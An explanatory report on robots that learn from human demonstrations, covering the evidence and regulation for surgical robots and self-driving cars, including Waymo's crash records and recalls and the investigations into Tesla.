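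A patient under anaesthetic, or a frail person being lifted from a bed to a chair by a robot, can't step back if the robot behaves strangely, as a factory worker could. Stopping the robot doesn't necessarily protect them either. If a surgical robot freezes with an artery partly cut, the patient keeps bleeding until someone closes the artery. The aborted rabbit operation ended well partly because the robot stopped before the policy had touched any tissue.

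Developers can't close these gaps by testing on people, because an ethics committee will want evidence of safety first. That evidence comes from dead tissue and animals, and it transfers imperfectly. When Yee and colleagues trained a policy on all their recordings from live rabbits, starting from one trained on dead rabbits barely reduced the error and didn't change whether the policy passed their checks. SRT-H faces a more basic obstacle, because its wrist cameras are too bulky to fit through the ports used in keyhole surgery. The robot used in a living body will therefore have to differ from the one that was tested.

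With sensors on hand-held instruments, surgeons could record ordinary operations on people at little added risk. Developers could then check which actions a policy would have proposed at each moment. But, like any check on recordings, this can't show how the policy's errors would build up if it were controlling the instruments.

### Medical device rules in late 2026

Researchers often grade surgical robots' autonomy from 0 to 5. ZME Science puts da Vinci at 0 and SRT-H at 4, which means high autonomy under human supervision. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) used a similar scale that starts at 1. It covered 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 86% were at Level 1, where the robot assists a surgeon who stays in control, and 6% reached Level 3, the highest level found. The FDA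 had recognised only two of the 49 as using machine learning.

The FDA authorises devices for stated uses and doesn't assign these levels itself. It often authorises a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker of a learned policy that clips arteries would have trouble finding an equivalent, so it would probably have to take a more demanding route and supply clinical data. Krieger expects smaller functions to come first, such as suction or holding tissue, and notes that the FDA has already approved a camera system that follows the surgery by itself.

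The FDA addresses retraining through the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Retraining SRT-H on more organs of the same kind, with a fixed test for each version, might fit such a plan. Extending it to inflamed gallbladders or to the dissection probably wouldn't. Having a plan also doesn't settle how many operations are enough to test each new version.

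In the European Union, a surgical robot needs a certificate under the Medical Device Regulation from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the manufacturer's evidence. The AI Act adds duties for AI in products that need such a check, including duties on risk management, training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Like the FDA's plans, the Act allows for changes that the developer specified at the first assessment.

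These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements and relying on device law instead. The Medical Device Regulation applies to surgical robots in the meantime.

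A robot arm that only carries water to a bedside may not count as a medical device, because the classification depends on whether its maker intends it for a medical purpose. If it doesn't count, general rules for machinery and products apply, even though the arm works next to a patient.

### Who is responsible when a clinician must intervene

Krieger wants a surgeon to supervise the robot at all times and take over if necessary. This makes the surgeon part of the safety case and an obvious person to blame if something goes wrong.

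In the United States, an injured patient can sue the clinician or hospital for negligence and the manufacturer for a defective product or inadequate warnings. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington State Supreme Court held that the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so a patient harmed by a defective learned policy won't have to prove that its developer was careless. Once its duties apply, the EU's AI Act will require developers to make effective oversight possible and hospitals to assign it to people with the right training.

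It is still unclear which errors a supervisor can fairly be expected to catch. The rabbit robot's instruments could move at up to 5 centimetres per second. If a surgeon needs one second to notice an error and react, the tip may already have travelled 5 centimetres, several times the width of a human bile duct. It would be unreasonable to blame the surgeon for that delay. A developer that relies on intervention to keep the risk acceptable should have to show how often surgeons who aren't expecting a failure notice it in time. The hospital would then be responsible for providing a trained supervisor with no other task, and the supervisor for acting on what she could see. Recordings of the policy's commands, the alarms and the moment of takeover would help establish afterwards who had failed.

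Krieger hopes such robots will help surgeons late in the day, when they may be tired. But a tired surgeon is also slower to notice when the robot is about to make a mistake, such as clipping the wrong tube.

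## Driving learned from human drivers

Driving suits learning from demonstration better than most hospital work. Millions of people drive every day, in vehicles that can record how they steer and use the pedals. The policy can then control the same model of car, which avoids most of the correspondence problem. The recordings may still leave out things the driver noticed, such as a siren.

Imitation is also difficult in traffic because other road users react to the car. A recording shows only how they responded to the human driver, and they may respond differently if a policy merges half a second later. Recordings of ordinary driving also contain few dangerous situations. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, cites a rate of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles in the United States in 2022. At that rate, 100,000 miles of ordinary driving would include a third of a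 crash on average.

### Teaching a car to recover

Like ALVINN, its successors needed examples of steering back from the edge of the road. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) described NVIDIA's DAVE-2, a network with about 250,000 weights that turned the image from one front camera into a steering command. They collected about 72 hours of recordings of people driving and drew the training data from them.

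The recording car had three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras showed the road roughly as it would look if the car had drifted to that side. Software generated further views, including some in which the car pointed in the wrong direction, by treating everything below the horizon as flat ground. This distorted other cars and trees, but Bojarski and colleagues found that it did little harm to training. The software paired each view with a steering command that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

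On a typical drive in New Jersey, DAVE-2 steered the car about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. It also steered for 10 miles on a divided highway without the driver taking over. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulations, 98% would mean one takeover about every five minutes.

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network to plan a Waymo car's path rather than only steer. Separate perception software drew a simplified map of the scene from above, with the road, the route, the traffic lights and a box for each road user. From this map, the network predicted the car's path for the next two seconds, and other software converted the path into steering and braking. The researchers trained the network on about 26 million examples, or 60 days of continuous driving. With imitation alone, the car sometimes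 got stuck behind a parked car or hit it.

They therefore altered some of the recorded paths. The software shifted the middle of a path by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve that led back to the original end point. Some of these invented paths hit other vehicles or left the road. The researchers kept them, because they had also added penalties for both, and the real recordings contained no collisions to penalise. The collision penalty at step $k$ was

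$$L_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B_k(x,y)\,O_k(x,y).$$

Here $B_k(x,y)$ is the network's predicted probability that the car will cover point $(x,y)$ of a drawing $W$ points wide and $H$ points high. $O_k$ is 1 where there is another road user and 0 elsewhere. If a cyclist occupies 50 points and the network gives each point a 30% chance of being covered by the car, the cyclist adds 15 to the sum. On a random half of the examples, training also switched off the terms that reward copying the driver, so that the penalties had more influence.

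Bansal and colleagues ran 20 simulated encounters with a parked car. The complete version hit it in 10% of them, while the versions that lacked the last step hit it in about half. In another test, where the car started off course on a bend, the complete version always recovered and the cloned policy never did. The cloned policy had the lower error on held-out recordings, so this error was again a misleading measure. The complete version also drove a real car, although the researchers judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

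### Adding a reward for safety

ChauffeurNet learned about collisions from altered recordings, without practising. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, let the policy practise in a simulator and combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Most of them worked at Waymo. Their method, BC-SAC, looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right].$$

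The first term is the reward collected in practice, and the second is the log probability that the policy gives to the actions in the recordings $D$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Both terms guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover well, but the reward matters more in unfamiliar ones.

Because imitation supplies most of the driving style, the reward can be simple. It deals only with the distance to other vehicles and to the edge of the road:

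$$R = \min(d_{\text{vehicle}} - 1,\, 0) + \min(d_{\text{edge}} - 1,\, 0),$$

where both distances are in metres, $d_{\text{edge}}$ is negative once the car has left the road, and the second term can't fall below −2. A car that is 0.4 metres from another vehicle and 3 metres inside the edge scores −0.6. The reward doesn't mention red lights or lane markings, so the policy has to learn traffic rules from the recordings.

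The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A classifier ranked the segments by how likely one of Waymo's planning programs was to crash or nearly crash in them. Each policy was trained on the hardest 10% of segments, and the table shows the share of segments in which it hit something or left the road. The last column compares the distance each policy covered with the human driver's.

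| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All segments | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation, with practice | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 55% less often than behaviour cloning and 38% less often than adversarial imitation. Over all segments, adversarial imitation did slightly better than BC-SAC, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. BC-SAC also covered less distance, which may have helped it avoid some collisions. In another experiment, a small reward for progress made the car travel further without many more failures.

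The other vehicles in the simulation repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react, so if the policy slowed down earlier than the human driver had, the car behind could drive into it. Of the 40 failures the researchers classified for each method, 15 of BC-SAC's were of this kind, compared with 6 for adversarial imitation. On a real road, some of those drivers would have braked. The test is good evidence that a reward helps in difficult situations, but its failure rates don't predict how often the policy would crash in real traffic.

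### What companies say about their training

Commercial systems now combine imitation with other methods. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. Tesla trains it on recordings from customers' cars and also uses a learned simulator. Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, also trains a single network on recorded driving. Its GAIA models generate video of situations its cars rarely encounter. In December 2025, Waymo described training its driving software with a simulator and a "critic", a model that identifies poor driving. A separate layer in the car checks the software's proposed paths.

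These descriptions don't specify which recordings the companies keep, how much weight they give to imitation, or how often a check overrides the network. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a particular manoeuvre was learned from human drivers, learned from a reward, or imposed by a rule.

Many drivers make rolling stops, slowing down at a stop sign without halting, and a policy that copied them would learn to break the law. The best-documented Tesla case, however, came from a feature the company added deliberately, not from copying drivers. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because its test software let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour when it detected no pedestrians or moving cars nearby. Tesla disabled the feature with a software update. Later versions rely much more on recorded driving, and according to some accounts, drivers' rolling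 stops entered the training data. Tesla hasn't published the recordings or its rules for selecting them, so the claim is hard to confirm.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

If outsiders can't inspect the training, they can still count crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how many miles this would take. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet that matched this rate with 95% confidence would need

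$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers.

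Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). This is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but it doesn't complete their test. At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of one, fell, and was hit by another car, whose driver fled, according to *Data* (2026), a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix. The human death rate also includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's total covers only city streets. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

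### Current crash records

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. The table gives Waymo's own figures for 220.6 million miles in five US cities up to March 2026. Waymo (2026) counts every crash, regardless of fault. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the approximate number of Waymo crashes in each row, with the human rate taken as exact.

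| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% | 83% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% | 77% to 86% |

The first row is based on only about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. After another three months and 50 million miles, the reductions were almost the same, at 95% for serious injuries and 82% for all injuries.

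The reduction also varies by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars were in 13 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 340 for human drivers. They were in 73 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 139. A car can avoid running a red light, but it has less control over whether another driver hits it from behind.

Waymo employees published an earlier comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

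The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. Over roughly 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, making Waymo's rate 68% lower (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). Waymo's rate is based on about 64 crashes, so from chance alone the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, Clubic reports.

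### Are the comparisons fair?

All these results depend on an estimate of how often people would have crashed on the same roads. Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, while Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage or injury. To allow for this, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%. Waymo also weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in some districts than others.

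*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. Empty cars have nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving any better. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, so empty miles probably explain only a small part of the difference.

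Some critics say the comparison pits a new car full of expensive sensors against an average car, which may be old and have a distracted driver, and so mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo responds with a study of insurance claims that it carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than cars in general and 90% fewer than cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. This suggests that newer equipment explains little of the gap, although the study wasn't independent of Waymo. The comparison still includes drunk and tired drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with an attentive driver.

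Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports two further objections. David Harkey, president of the IIHS, said the current system for collecting data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, argued that overall figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

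There is still strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often on their usual city streets. The IIHS found a large reduction in its own analysis, and none of these complications easily explains a difference that big. But the evidence applies to the whole system, which combines learned networks with laser scanners, radar, detailed maps and hand-written rules. Remote staff can also give a car information when its software can't resolve a situation. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drove all of these miles on streets Waymo had mapped in advance. Waymo's record would therefore be very weak evidence that a camera-only policy trained on the same human recordings was safe.

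The crash record also combines many software versions. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and only afterward uses the crash record to check whether that decision was sound.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 involve failures that a low crash rate can hide. In December 2025, it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that engineers had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, so it could treat a car that had correctly stopped for a bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on. This fault came from a deliberate design choice, so better demonstrations might not have prevented it. Waymo said that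 none of these incidents had caused a collision, so they don't appear in the crash comparisons.

Waymo's fix may not have worked. On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, began investigating it. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every car (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

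Other recalls involved rare driving conditions. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed for a flooded section of a 40-mile-per-hour road but still drove into the water. Waymo restricted its cars in bad weather the same day and then recalled 3,791 of them, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways, which had happened at least 13 times (Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026)). It had already suspended freeway driving while it worked on a solution. It evidently resumed later, because California barred its cars from freeways in November after a series of incidents in construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and issued a new recall over closed lanes, for which it was still developing a remedy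 (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026)). At the same time, it issued another recall concerning officers directing traffic by hand. One car had followed an officer's directions and then had a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

The crash comparisons exclude freeways, so even a perfect record on city streets would not have revealed the construction-zone problem. The same difficulty arises when a hospital moves a robot arm to a new ward.

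In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school. Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles per hour to below 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating, and may ask whether a careful driver would have been going 17 miles per hour there.

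### Investigations of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) is harder to assess because, in most of its cars, a driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over. The crash rate for these cars therefore measures the software and the driver together, and a low rate could mean that drivers catch many of the software's mistakes.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. The investigation covers 2.9 million vehicles, and by December NHTSA was examining 62 complaints (Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Many of the drivers in accidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers they must be ready to intervene.

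Hill and Parkinson (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, November 2026) identified three more fatal crashes in federal records. "Engaged" means the system was reportedly on, not that it caused the crash. The public versions of the records are redacted, so it is hard for outsiders to judge the cause. Without the number of miles driven in similar conditions, a list of crashes also can't show whether the system is better or worse than a human driver.

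On 3 September 2026, Tesla also started a commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which passengers can't take over because they have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an inquiry into the technical data behind Tesla's claim that the car meets federal safety standards. In October, the agency began reviewing a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries. A policy could learn to speed from human drivers, but the petition doesn't establish that the cars were speeding, or what caused it if they were.

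### What regulators require as evidence

In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that a vehicle meets the federal standards, as Tesla did with the Cybercab. Those standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and include no driving test for the software. NHTSA doesn't approve a driving system before it goes on the road. It requires companies to report crashes, investigates possible defects and can order recalls, so the strongest federal evidence tends to come after the cars are in use. States can add their own conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

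Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be authorised before they are used on the road. To qualify, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The government must write safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act also makes it an offence for companies to withhold or falsify certain safety information. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

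A United Nations working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026. It would require the manufacturer to have an audited system for managing safety and to present a safety case. Authorities would check the claims with tests on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer would have to monitor and report on its vehicles in use. Like the British Act's requirements, these would apply whether or not the software learned from human drivers.

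The British standard of a careful and competent driver is also stricter than the average human crash rate used in most comparisons. Nobody has measured how often careful and competent drivers crash on the same streets, so a company could show that its cars crash far less often than the average driver and still need other evidence that they meet the legal standard.
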